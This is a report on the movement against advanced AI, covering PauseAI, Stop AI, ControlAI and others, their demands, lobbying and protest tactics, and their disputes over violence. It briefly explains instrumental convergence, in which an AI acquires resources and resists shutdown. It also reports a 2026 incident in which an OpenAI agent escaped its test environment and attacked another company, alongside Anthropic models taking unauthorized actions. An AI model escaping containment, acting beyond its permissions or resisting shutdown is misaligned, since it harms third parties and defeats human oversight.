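# Tactics and Internal Disputes in Movements Concerned with AI Risk, Including over Violence

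## The groups, their demands and their tactics since 2023

Since 2023, a small social movement has formed around the claim that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humans. Its members want companies and governments to slow or stop the work they think leads to these outcomes. Some brief legislators, some march, and a few sit in front of office doors until the police carry them away. They also argue, often bitterly, about which of these tactics helps and how to talk about the danger without seeming to excuse violence.

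### Why some people expect extinction

The groups fear superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower threshold, though people use the term loosely. OpenAI defines it as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

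The argument is roughly that engineers train AI systems on data instead of writing their behaviour by hand, and have no reliable way to check which goals a system has picked up. Giving a system the goals its makers intend is called the "alignment" problem. If a very capable system ends up with a goal that is slightly off, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown will probably help it achieve that goal, whatever it is. Researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates it with a machine whose only instruction is to maximise the number of paperclips, and which gets rid of humans along the way without any malice. The protest group Stop AI compares the situation to what humans have done to many less intelligent species. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) describes a man now on hunger strike who wants the company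 to explain instrumental convergence on every one of its products.

People dispute every step of this argument. Experts disagree about what the risk looks like and how likely any given scenario is, as Morgan (2026) notes, and some worry more about humans misusing AI for war or terror. But the worry extends beyond protesters. In May 2023 the heads of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI signed a statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026 Axios quoted an insider who said "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". PauseAI US, another of the protest groups, cites a 1 in 6 chance of extinction, based on surveys of AI researchers. That figure is an average of opinions, not a measurement, though a much smaller number would still alarm most people.

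Under this belief, there would be no second attempt and the deadline may be close, which makes the choice of tactics unusually urgent. The deadline has to do with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, so that progress could suddenly become much faster than any parliament can act. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that its technology had passed a threshold that called for precautions against self-improvement, according to Davis's *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (2026). Not everyone believes the company's warnings about self-improvement, as the title of Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics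 aren't convinced* indicates.

If dangerous AI will arrive soon, a campaign on course to win in 2040 would be too late. Stop AI reasons that wrongly assuming there is little time does little harm, while wrongly assuming there is plenty could mean losing everything. It concludes that people should do whatever they can short of violence, and that a criminal record will not matter if everyone is dead. But the same urgency can also be a reason for caution, because a stunt that makes the whole cause look deranged could waste the only chance to succeed. PauseAI, the largest protest network, tells its members that outsiders often dismiss their concerns as crazy and that they need to be extra careful not to look it. Groups that agree on the urgency can therefore choose different tactics, depending on their theory of change, which is their account of how their actions will bring about their goal.

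### Who the groups are

Most of the campaigning targets the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* and Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) trace the protest groups' origins. The two research institutes in the table are older than the protests and supplied many of the ideas behind them.

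| Group | Founded | Founders | Demand | Main tactics | Law-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 2000, under another name | Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins | International halt to work towards superintelligence | Research, books, policy advice | Organises none |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | 2014 | Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others | 2023: six-month pause. 2025: no superintelligence until two conditions hold | Open letters, policy papers, grants | Organises none |
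| PauseAI | 2023 | Joep Meindertsma | Global pause until AI is safe and under democratic control | Demonstrations, volunteer lobbying | Forbids it |
| ControlAI | 2023 | Andrea Miotti | Nobody, anywhere, builds superintelligence | Briefing legislators, draft bills, advertising | Organises none |
| PauseAI US | 2024 | Holly Elmore | Treaty to pause frontier AI until it is safe | Lobbying, demonstrations | Forbids it |
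| Stop AI | 2024 | Sam Kirchner, Guido Reichstadter | Permanent ban on AGI | Blockades, demonstrations | Practises it, without violence |
| Stop the AI Race | First march in 2026 | Michaël Trazzi (organiser) | Each lab's chief promises to pause if all the others do | Marches on lab offices | Calls only for marches and rallies |

Despite the similar names, PauseAI US has been a California nonprofit separate from the international PauseAI since January 2024, and PauseAI has since publicly withdrawn its support, according to the LessWrong post *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. Stop AI's founders came from PauseAI, which would not let them break the law. FLI is PauseAI's largest single funder, and Nate Soares of MIRI has spoken at a Stop the AI Race march.

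Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, is sometimes an ally of several of these groups and often a target. It supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety work. Elmore and Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI in the UK, both came from effective altruism circles, and Elmore has grown more critical of the movement. Stop AI is openly hostile to it. In February 2025, one of the group's protesters climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference to verbally abuse the speaker and the audience.

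### What they are asking for

In this movement, "pause" can mean a halt to training more powerful models for a fixed time or a halt until certain conditions hold. The two would have very different results.

The demand for a fixed-time pause came first. In its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* of 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules.

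No lab paused, and *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) suggests that few signatories expected one to. In the weeks after the letter's publication, Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories, heard from 37 and spoke with 21 of them. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month halt, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter warn about. One, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". They signed to get the attention of regulators and the public, or to give nervous companies an excuse to go slower. The sample is small and self-selected, but it suggests that a group's demand may not reveal its theory of change.

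PauseAI wants a pause with no end date. Its proposal (PauseAI, 2024) calls for a treaty among all UN member states and an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would approve large training runs. Training beyond GPT-4's level could resume only with a guarantee of safety and under democratic control. PauseAI concedes that alignment may be unsolvable, in which case the pause would never end. FLI moved in a similar direction with its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which has about 134,000 signatures. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only with strong public support and broad scientific agreement that the work can proceed safely.

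Stop the AI Race sets a condition for starting a pause rather than for ending one. It asks the head of every major lab to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same. The writer Robin Sloan joined the July 2026 march largely because this demand is so neat, according to *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026). Labs say they cannot stop alone because a rival would overtake them, and a conditional promise does not expose them to that risk. In the same month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies petitioned Washington to back an international framework for slowing development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The weak point of the group's demand is presumably the requirement that every lab commit credibly, since if one lab refuses or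 cannot be inspected, the others do not have to pause.

Stop AI wants a permanent ban. It wants governments to end work on general-purpose models, disband the companies that build only those, and destroy every existing model at or above GPT-4's level. It argues that no experiment could ever show that a superintelligent system will stay safe forever. The main difference from PauseAI's demand is that PauseAI leaves open that somebody might one day show such a system is safe enough. Stop AI would staff its proposed federal AI agency only with people who believe that controlling such a system is impossible. Critics could object that no technology can be shown to be safe forever, to which Stop AI would answer that few other technologies could kill everyone.

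The same demands are more drastic now than they were in 2023. GPT-4 was at the frontier in March of that year, and a ban set at that level would now cover nearly every commercially important model.

### Tactics, from letters to attacks

Open letters are the mildest tactic, and almost every group uses them. Lobbying is the next mildest. ControlAI has specialised in it, and PauseAI US reports 194 meetings with lawmakers and over 5,000 calls and emails from supporters.

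Marches stayed small for a long time. Before 2025, the largest protest by PauseAI's UK branch had drawn fewer than 50 people, according to its organiser in *One year of PauseAI UK*. On 21 March 2026, nearly 200 people marched on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in San Francisco, according to Futurism. Anthropic had just removed a pause commitment from its safety policy, which Trazzi (2026) complained about in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* when announcing the march. Hundreds of people turned out in July.

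A hunger strike breaks no law in itself and harms only the striker, but it puts far more moral pressure on the target. So far the strikers have acted as individuals, even when they had ties to a group. Reichstadter fasted for 30 days outside Anthropic in September 2025, but by Morgan's account he had left Stop AI the month before. Trazzi followed his example outside Google DeepMind in London. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reported that Elliot Callender, aged 22, reached the tenth day of his strike outside Anthropic on 2 December 2026.

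Blockades take the movement into direct action, which means acting on the target itself, for instance by obstructing a door, instead of asking an authority to act. When people do this openly, without violence and for a public cause, usually accepting arrest, it is civil disobedience. Stop AI is the only group in the table that has made civil disobedience a method. It announced a sit-in at OpenAI's gate for 21 October 2024, and one of its organisers stressed in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024) that the group would refuse to work with anyone whose plans were not peaceful. Police arrested three of its members at OpenAI's doors in February 2025. Cases like theirs raise the question of a necessity defence, the plea that breaking a law was justified as the way to prevent a greater and imminent harm.

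None of the groups in the table uses property damage as a tactic. The closest any organised group came was in summer 2025, when two activists from Extinction Rebellion, a climate group, sprayed chalk on the windows of Meta's New York offices. The serious cases involve individuals. In April 2026 a 20-year-old man, Daniel Moreno-Gama, allegedly tried to firebomb the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then to smash the glass doors of the company's headquarters with a chair. He had posted on PauseAI's public chat server, but both PauseAI and Stop AI said he was never a member, and both condemned the attack. Kirchner's case is harder for the movement because he was a founder of Stop AI. In November 2025 he allegedly struck a fellow leader of the group and said that nonviolence was over for him. Stop AI expelled him and warned police and AI companies that he might be dangerous.

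All the groups that have taken a public position on violence reject it, though for different reasons. Their reasons can be principled (violence is wrong) or strategic (violence fails), and a group can hold both. The difference only shows when somebody argues that violence would work. PauseAI gives protesters a strategic reason in its code of conduct, where it calls violence "the quickest way to undermine our message". Stop AI also gives mostly strategic reasons in its proposal, but at a vigil in late 2025 its members prayed for the people who work at the AI companies and called their lives sacred.

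Social scientists call it a radical flank effect when a movement's radicals raise or lower support for its moderates or its goals. Stop AI's blockades might make PauseAI look reasonable by comparison, or make all AI protesters look dangerous.

### Why "anti-AI" is a contested label

Journalists often call all of these groups "anti-AI". When Transformer did so in November 2025, PauseAI supporters immediately objected, with one insisting that the group is "anti-AGI", and the outlet amended its article. The objection has some merit, since PauseAI exempts narrow systems such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, uses AI to translate its website, and says it does not want "purity spirals" about being against AI. Sloan would not have attended the July march if it had been about the general idea that AI is bad.

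The label fits Stop AI better. The group says it does "not necessarily" want to ban all AI, but it would ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video. It would also eventually limit the training of any neural network to 10<sup>12</sup> arithmetic operations, which a modern laptop can perform in seconds. Together, these measures would rule out almost all of today's AI. The big marches are mixed as well. Before the one in July, Trazzi quoted the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that about half the participants would come from the kind of groups that oppose data centres.

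The name has practical consequences. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it is easy to confuse people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. That confusion became damaging to the groups after the attack on Altman's home.

### Chronology

- **22 March 2023:** FLI publishes its open letter calling for a six-month pause.
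- **May 2023:** Meindertsma founds PauseAI in Utrecht, and the heads of three frontier labs sign the statement on extinction risk.
- **2024:** Kirchner and Reichstadter found Stop AI after their break with PauseAI.
- **February 2025:** Police arrest three Stop AI protesters for blocking OpenAI's doors.
- **September 2025:** Reichstadter and Trazzi go on hunger strike outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind.
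- **Autumn 2025:** FLI calls for a prohibition on superintelligence.
- **November 2025:** OpenAI tells staff in San Francisco to shelter in place after callers report threats by Kirchner.
- **21 March 2026:** Stop the AI Race leads nearly 200 people past three labs in San Francisco.
- **10 April 2026:** An attacker tries to firebomb Altman's home.
- **11 July 2026:** Hundreds march on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, reported.
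- **19 November 2026:** Police arrest at least four people, Reichstadter among them, for blocking Anthropic's doors on the day its shares begin trading, according to Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*.
- **23 November 2026:** Callender begins posting daily updates from his hunger strike outside Anthropic, which continues into December.

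## The case for lobbying and persuasion without street protest

Very few people decide how fast AI develops. The heads of about half a dozen labs choose what to train next, and a small number of ministers and senior officials could overrule them. Many people who fear superintelligence therefore conclude that they should talk to these decision-makers or work for them, and that protesting outside their offices is at best a distraction.

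*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) offers some theoretical support for lobbying and persuasion. It examines six years of campaigning by AI researchers and engineers, treating them as an "epistemic community", a network of experts whom officials accept as authorities on their subject. Such networks tend to persuade governments when an issue is prominent but uncertain, when the experts have access to decision-makers and respected data to show them, and when they get involved early, while officials still see the question as technical. They also need to look more credible and more united than their opponents.

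Protest could undermine several of these conditions, since it makes a technical question political and groups together people with very different worries. Belfield also credits the researchers' bargaining power, which comes from being hard to replace, so he was not arguing against confrontation. In April 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a US Defense Department contract, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. On that reasoning, the petition that more than 1,200 AI company employees signed in July 2026 should worry a lab more than a march of the same size.

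Another reason to avoid street protest is the fear of looking like cranks. A commenter on the forum LessWrong found the arguments for doom "quite solid", but saw how many people thought them absurd and wondered whether those people were right. If even people who accept the argument have such doubts, a lawmaker who first meets it on a placard may never agree to a briefing. *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (Alfour, 2026) reports that some experts advised campaigners not to mention extinction to politicians at all. They thought the subject was too far outside the "Overton window", the range of ideas a politician can discuss without seeming extreme, and recommended "current issues" instead.

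### ControlAI's campaign

ControlAI set out to test that advice. Gabriel Alfour devised its strategy, the Direct Institutional Plan, which has two parts according to ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*: design policies against superintelligence, then inform every relevant person in the democratic process. The most detailed account of how this works in Britain comes from lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. The writer and a co-author belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest. The method runs roughly as follows:

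1. Staff contact lawmakers cold. ControlAI started in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts, and about three people do the UK work.
2. They brief anyone who agrees to meet, usually one to one. Most lawmakers have never heard of superintelligence, so the briefing starts from the beginning. The evidence Alfour shows most often is the 2023 extinction statement that the heads of the labs signed.
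3. They ask the lawmaker to sign a short statement.
4. ControlAI publishes the name and encourages the lawmaker to speak out.
5. It helps supporters take parliamentary action, such as a debate, an amendment or a bill.

Alfour thinks persuasion is the easiest part of lobbying, because lawmakers already care about staying alive. In his experience, the hard parts are getting their attention, informing them, and finding something a single representative can do.

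By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, after more than 160 meetings. Almost half of those who were not supporters before their briefing went on to sign. UK subscribers sent over 10,000 emails, but these won perhaps only five to ten signatures. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* gives the latest totals as more than 400 lawmakers briefed in the US, UK, Canada and Germany, with over 125 supporters in the UK and over 30 in Canada.

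The British signatories agreed that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and that the UK should introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI, but they did not endorse a ban. The Canadian campaign goes further and asks for an international regime to prohibit superintelligence, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*. Miotti (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 impact report*, says this work should lead enough countries to fear superintelligence as much as nuclear war, pass national bans, and enforce an international ban with inspections and sanctions.

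lgonza compared ControlAI's campaign, which gathered 125 signatures, with eight others in the UK and ranked it at or near the top for speed. It gained about 94 supporters a year, against 45 for Zero Hour, a small climate campaign that relied on pressure from constituents. But only about half of ControlAI's Westminster supporters sit in the House of Commons, while the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year. The People's Pledge had a large advantage, since 61% of the public already agreed with it.

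The comparison also weakens the case for relying only on inside lobbying. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign won the clearest legislative victory in the set, the Climate Change Act of 2008, with around 200,000 people writing to their MPs and a coalition of over 100 organisations. That suggests briefings can build a list of sympathisers quickly, but passing a law may also require public support.

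A critic replying to Alfour on LessWrong was unimpressed for a different reason. Of the 112 lawmakers who had signed by then, the critic counted only 35 MPs, and a motion about chatbots had recently attracted 33. The critic also looked up five of ControlAI's MPs at random and found that only one had spoken about superintelligence. Another commenter distinguished "fake" political actions, such as signing a vague statement, from "real" ones, such as passing a law that costs somebody a lot of money. Alfour answered that the critic had missed his point, which was that the experts were wrong to call the subject unmentionable. He seems right about that, but it is a smaller claim than his other one, that ControlAI has a reliable pipeline that only needs more money.

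Later events helped his case. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and a cross-party group tabled an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence in the UK, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to support the bill, but the government refused (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). So a good number of lawmakers will back an outright ban, not just vague regulation. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November, though bills from individual MPs very rarely become law.

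Supporters may also want different things, as the signatories of the 2023 pause letter did. Luciana Berger, who leads the campaign in the House of Lords, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would mean both formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat and "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI capabilities. The two aims are compatible, but a government could make the investment without recognizing the threat.

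ControlAI also talks mostly to people who don't make the decisions. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between UK ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one. ControlAI concentrates on ordinary MPs and peers, so the comparison is not quite fair, but access to ministers was supposed to be the main advantage of working quietly. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour say they think $50 million a year would give them a concrete chance of an international ban on ASI within a few years. A LessWrong reader commenting on *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* objected that the 10% was based on "gut feeling", according to a footnote. For scale, Miotti says Washington lobbyists were paid nearly $130 million for AI-related work in 2025.

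### Why ControlAI attacks the main funder of AI safety

ControlAI, which briefs peers, criticises at length the largest funder of AI safety work, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving). Both prefer persuasion to protest, but they disagree about whom to persuade and whether to do it in public.

ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* accuses Open Philanthropy of an "undemocratic" plan. It says the funder assumes that somebody will build superintelligence soon and tries to make sure that "responsible" people are in charge when that happens. ControlAI points to a grant to OpenAI that came with a board seat for Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, his family ties to Anthropic's founders, his later job at Anthropic, and large grants to organisations that place advisers in the US government. ControlAI complains that nobody ever told the public about the danger or asked people what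 they wanted.

Open Philanthropy denies having an "institutional view" on AI. Paying for advisers does not by itself show that it wants to bypass voters, since any funder that wanted officials to understand AI would probably do the same. Open Philanthropy's ties to Anthropic are a stronger reason for concern, because a funder with close links to a lab may judge that lab's promises generously without meaning to.

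Alfour says that potential donors to ControlAI have repeatedly asked him why they should not fund something less troublesome. He blames what he calls "the Spectre", a collective habit of finding clever reasons not to tell ordinary people about the risk of extinction. ControlAI extends this criticism to groups that test AI models for dangerous abilities, because nothing obliges a company to stop when a test goes badly. But such tests also give lobbyists evidence to show people. The critic who looked up the five MPs noticed that the one who had spoken about superintelligence relied heavily on experiments by Apollo, a testing group.

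Not everyone accepts ControlAI as a model of candour. Before it focused on superintelligence, it campaigned against deepfakes. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called that campaign misleading and suspected that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour rejected the charge and defended the campaign's arguments. Miotti answered similar accusations by listing public warnings about extinction that he and his colleagues had made since 2023.

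### The dispute inside effective altruism

This argument has been sharpest within effective altruism, where people who agree about the danger are divided over whether to fund or join public campaigns.

People wary of street protest give several reasons for their caution. Nobody knows how the public would receive a pause movement, or how much useful safety work people can do inside the labs, so reasonable people will disagree about strategy. Experts who use simple slogans may lose the trust of those they advise. One commenter asked Elmore for figures on what PauseAI US had achieved and at what cost, and wondered how she could be so confident without them. That is an obvious question in effective altruism, a movement built on comparing charities by results. Protest groups also risk being blamed for each other's actions. Another commenter blamed PauseAI for Stop AI's disruption of an effective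 altruism conference, and had to withdraw the charge.

Elmore had spent about ten years in the effective altruism movement, organising at Harvard and working at the research group Rethink Priorities. Around the end of 2025 she told effective altruists that she no longer considered herself one of them and had stopped trying to convince them. Her reasons were partly practical. The year before, she had spent a great deal of time answering demanding questions for a vote on how to distribute donations, and PauseAI US ranked well but narrowly missed the money. She also said that effective altruists stayed away from her protests and then cited the small turnout as proof that protest does not work.

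Her deeper complaint was that most objections to a pause came down to fear of losing access to the AI industry, where the prestigious jobs are. She alleged that Open Philanthropy had misled her in 2023 about why it would not explore a pause, and that it was serving Anthropic's interests, though she offered no evidence of that motive. She also thought her critics misunderstood the strategy when they treated anything less than a full global pause as failure, because public pressure could also help win smaller safety measures. She considered further debate useless: "What will change your minds is Pause sentiment becoming more popular".

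Several replies came from people who largely agreed with her. One sympathiser said she was portraying a whole community as hollow and driving away undecided people. She took this as a threat to withdraw support. A colleague then pointed out that the sympathiser had worked on a project defending grassroots outreach to Congress. Others thought her bluntness would attract people who were already disillusioned. The vote and the approval that many of her critical posts received showed that effective altruists were not united against her. Her quarrel was mainly with the movement's funders and professional core.

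Some of those funders have defended their ties to the labs. Jaan Tallinn, the FLI co-founder, invested in Anthropic and has called criticism of such investments fair. He argues, however, that prominent AI founders can raise money without him, while his returns pay for safety work, which the world will need most if AI advances quickly. That argument may be sound for an individual investor, but it does little to answer Elmore's concern about how depending on such returns affects a community's judgement.

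### Have the insiders succeeded?

If quiet persuasion works, it should affect what the labs do, and in 2026 the labs began to talk about slowing down. On 4 June Anthropic published a post on recursive self-improvement by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They reported that Claude, its AI model, was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, and that full self-improvement might come sooner than most institutions could handle (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). Anthropic wanted the world to be able to "slow or temporarily pause" frontier work while society and alignment research caught up (quoted in Futurism). A real pause would require several leading labs in several countries to stop on the same terms. Anthropic admitted that checking this would be difficult because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos.

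An optimist would count it as a success that people who worry about losing control of AI went to work at a lab, rose to the top of it, and now use its name to say that the world may need to stop. Governments have acted too. By September 2026, several US states had passed frontier AI safety laws. That month, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

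ControlAI read Anthropic's post very differently. In *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, it pointed out that wanting the option to pause is not the same as asking for a pause, and called the language "deliberately vague". It said the same of a post that Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI published soon afterwards. The context supports some suspicion. Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public the week before. In February it had dropped its promise never to train a system without first guaranteeing adequate safety measures. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said then that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone", a view that allows a lab to favour a pause indefinitely without ever beginning one.

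The labs did stop some work that summer, but only after things had gone wrong. In July an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own. Anthropic then halted its riskier reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for several weeks, and OpenAI committed to a two-week pause, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI also added monitoring that pauses a model automatically if staff cannot resolve an alert within 30 minutes, Fortune (2026) reported. These voluntary measures held up some of the companies' work but fell far short of a halt to frontier development. The lawmakers behind the state laws cited the same kind of incident in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety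 Laws* (2026). Years of persuasion may have prepared people to react, but they seem to have acted when they did because of the accidents.

It is also hard to say which persuaders deserve the credit. Anthropic's condition, that the other leading labs stop too, closely resembles what marchers had demanded outside its office in March.

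## The case for lawful public protest

A politician can be convinced by a briefing on AI risk and still do nothing about it. PauseAI's leaders give the hypothetical example of a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent presentation from ControlAI, decides it is probably true, and returns to the subjects her constituents write to her about. Acting would use up political capital, and voters would not reward her for it. PauseAI's leaders say they met a real case in Brussels in February 2026, when the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with them but asked for more public support. If they are right, lobbying stalls because politicians see no public demand for action, and protest is a way to show them that demand.

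### Turning private worry into pressure

PauseAI's argument starts from the claim that many people worry about AI but few say so. A 2023 YouGov poll for ControlAI found that 74% of the British public thought it crucial to stop AI from exceeding human capabilities, and 60% backed a global ban on AI smarter than humans (Campaign for AI Safety, 2023). But politicians know that answering a poll takes little effort.

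PauseAI thinks people keep the worry private because being wrong alone is much more embarrassing than being wrong in company. Its leaders compare this to choosing a restaurant for a date. A packed but mediocre place is safer than an empty one that is supposed to be wonderful, because if the food is bad, the crowd shares the blame. A visible movement provides that company, and each person who speaks up makes it a little easier for the next person, and eventually for a politician, to do the same.

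PauseAI takes its idea of what impresses politicians from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who listed worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. It also expects progress to come in bursts, when a shocking event briefly makes drastic action possible and only a movement that already exists can take advantage of it.

PauseAI insists on staying within the law. It wants its protests to show how many ordinary voters care, not defiance, and it leaves most policy drafting to groups such as ControlAI. PauseAI UK says that many of its members had never campaigned before, which makes it more appealing to people who are not very political. A teacher or an immigrant can join a lawful march without risking a criminal record. PauseAI also believes that being associated with violence would be catastrophic for it unless it quickly cut the connection.

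### Rules for protesters and chapters

Everyone who joins a PauseAI protest pledges to avoid "any form of physical or verbal aggression". Protesters also accept that they are "responsible for complying with all applicable local, regional, and national laws", the condition that Stop AI's founders could not accept. They must follow police instructions unless these conflict with their rights or safety, and report anyone who breaks the code. Under a rule headed "Action over doom", they agree to talk about solutions, because a hopeful atmosphere attracts more people.

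PauseAI's controls on volunteers apply mostly after they have joined. Anyone can attend its meetings or join its Discord chat server, and PauseAI treats this openness as one of its values. By mid-2026 about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. Every member signs a code of conduct, and experienced organisers help new local leaders. In Germany, a full-time volunteer travels to help run a local group's first event. The disadvantage of this openness is that somebody like Moreno-Gama could post on the server without belonging to the organisation.

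PauseAI controls its chapters more tightly than its volunteers. Each national chapter adopts the same core values, public positions and messaging guidance, and may add to them but not contradict them. The central team can revoke a chapter's licence to use the name. Local groups pass media requests to their national chapter, and important requests go to the communications director. PauseAI wants these controls because a movement that grows quickly could drift into general hostility to technology. The controls do not apply to PauseAI US, and one critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that nobody could judge PauseAI without understanding what PauseAI US had done.

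PauseAI's community code covers the forum and chat server as well as events. In it, the group asks members to "critique ideas, not people" and to report violations to a safeguarding contact. A separate safeguarding protocol sets out who is responsible when someone, including a minor, comes to harm.

### From two protesters to a thousand

PauseAI's list of past protests has fourteen entries for 2023, two of them not officially its own. The first protest that year was outside Google DeepMind in London in May, and the last was on 1 November at Bletchley Park, where Britain was hosting the first international AI safety summit. Others took place in San Francisco, Brussels, New York, Melbourne and the Netherlands, and there was an international day of protest on 21 October. The announcement *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* blamed the lack of strong legislation on politicians who mostly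 met the heads of AI companies.

The early crowds were tiny. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK recalled that he and the organiser, Alistair Stewart, were the only two people at the group's first protest (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). PauseAI's event page for a London protest on 21 November 2024 lists ten attendees.

PauseAI UK had more success with politicians, 63 of whom signed its August 2025 open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The company had not given the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months after the letter, it gave the institute early access to its next model, Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI UK suggests that the letter helped, though the timing alone is not enough to show that.

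PauseAI UK also lobbies. In December 2025 it helped organise a parliamentary debate on AI safety, sending every MP a memo and drafting some of the speeches. It then worked on amendments to a cybersecurity bill, including one under which the institute would be told about cyberattacks that use AI in new ways. It did this on about £100,000 a year. The 63 signatures came when its largest protest had probably drawn only a few dozen people. This suggests that MPs will sign a letter without a large protest first, although PauseAI could answer that signing a letter is much easier than passing a law.

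The first protest of any size came on 28 February 2026, when PauseAI UK marched through London with Pull the Plug, a new group focused on the present harms of AI. Estimates of the turnout vary wildly:

- PauseAI (2026) put the number at more than 300.
- The independent account, Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, gave an estimate of 300 at the peak. It also quoted Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, including a discussion afterwards.
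- A volunteer for the climate group Extinction Rebellion wrote of "thousands" in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026).

The first two are compatible, since people came and went. The third is almost certainly wrong.

Three weeks later, Stop the AI Race marched on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in San Francisco. Stop The AI Race (2026) had promised a nonviolent march, starting with a rally at Anthropic and ending with food in a park. Its event page later listed 189 people as having gone, close to the "nearly 200" in Futurism. Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in US history, though even 200 people would be a small crowd for a national record. Local television counted only "dozens" outside Anthropic (Campbell, 2026, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*). The crowd may have grown after the first stop, or the higher figure may come from the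 sign-up list.

The July march was somewhat larger, and Sloan put the crowd in the "low hundreds". But only about two dozen people came to a Stop the AI Race rally outside a software conference on 17 September, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026). About as many stood outside OpenAI on 20 October, during a walkout that another group organised in 50 US cities, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). Both rallies were on weekdays, which presumably kept some people away.

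In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could soon wipe out humanity. PauseAI volunteers helped organise an emergency protest, according to Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days, as news also spread of AI agents hacking companies. PauseAI had said it was preparing for this kind of moment.

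On 21 November PauseAI held what it described as its largest rally to date. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that around 1,000 people attended, but gives neither the location nor an independent count. If the figure is right, the rally was more than three times the size of the London march in February and a hundred times the attendance listed for the protest on the same date two years earlier. Attendance was still far below the number who had signed up in September, and PauseAI's theory depends on getting people who join a mailing list to come to protests.

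### A promise that depends on everyone else

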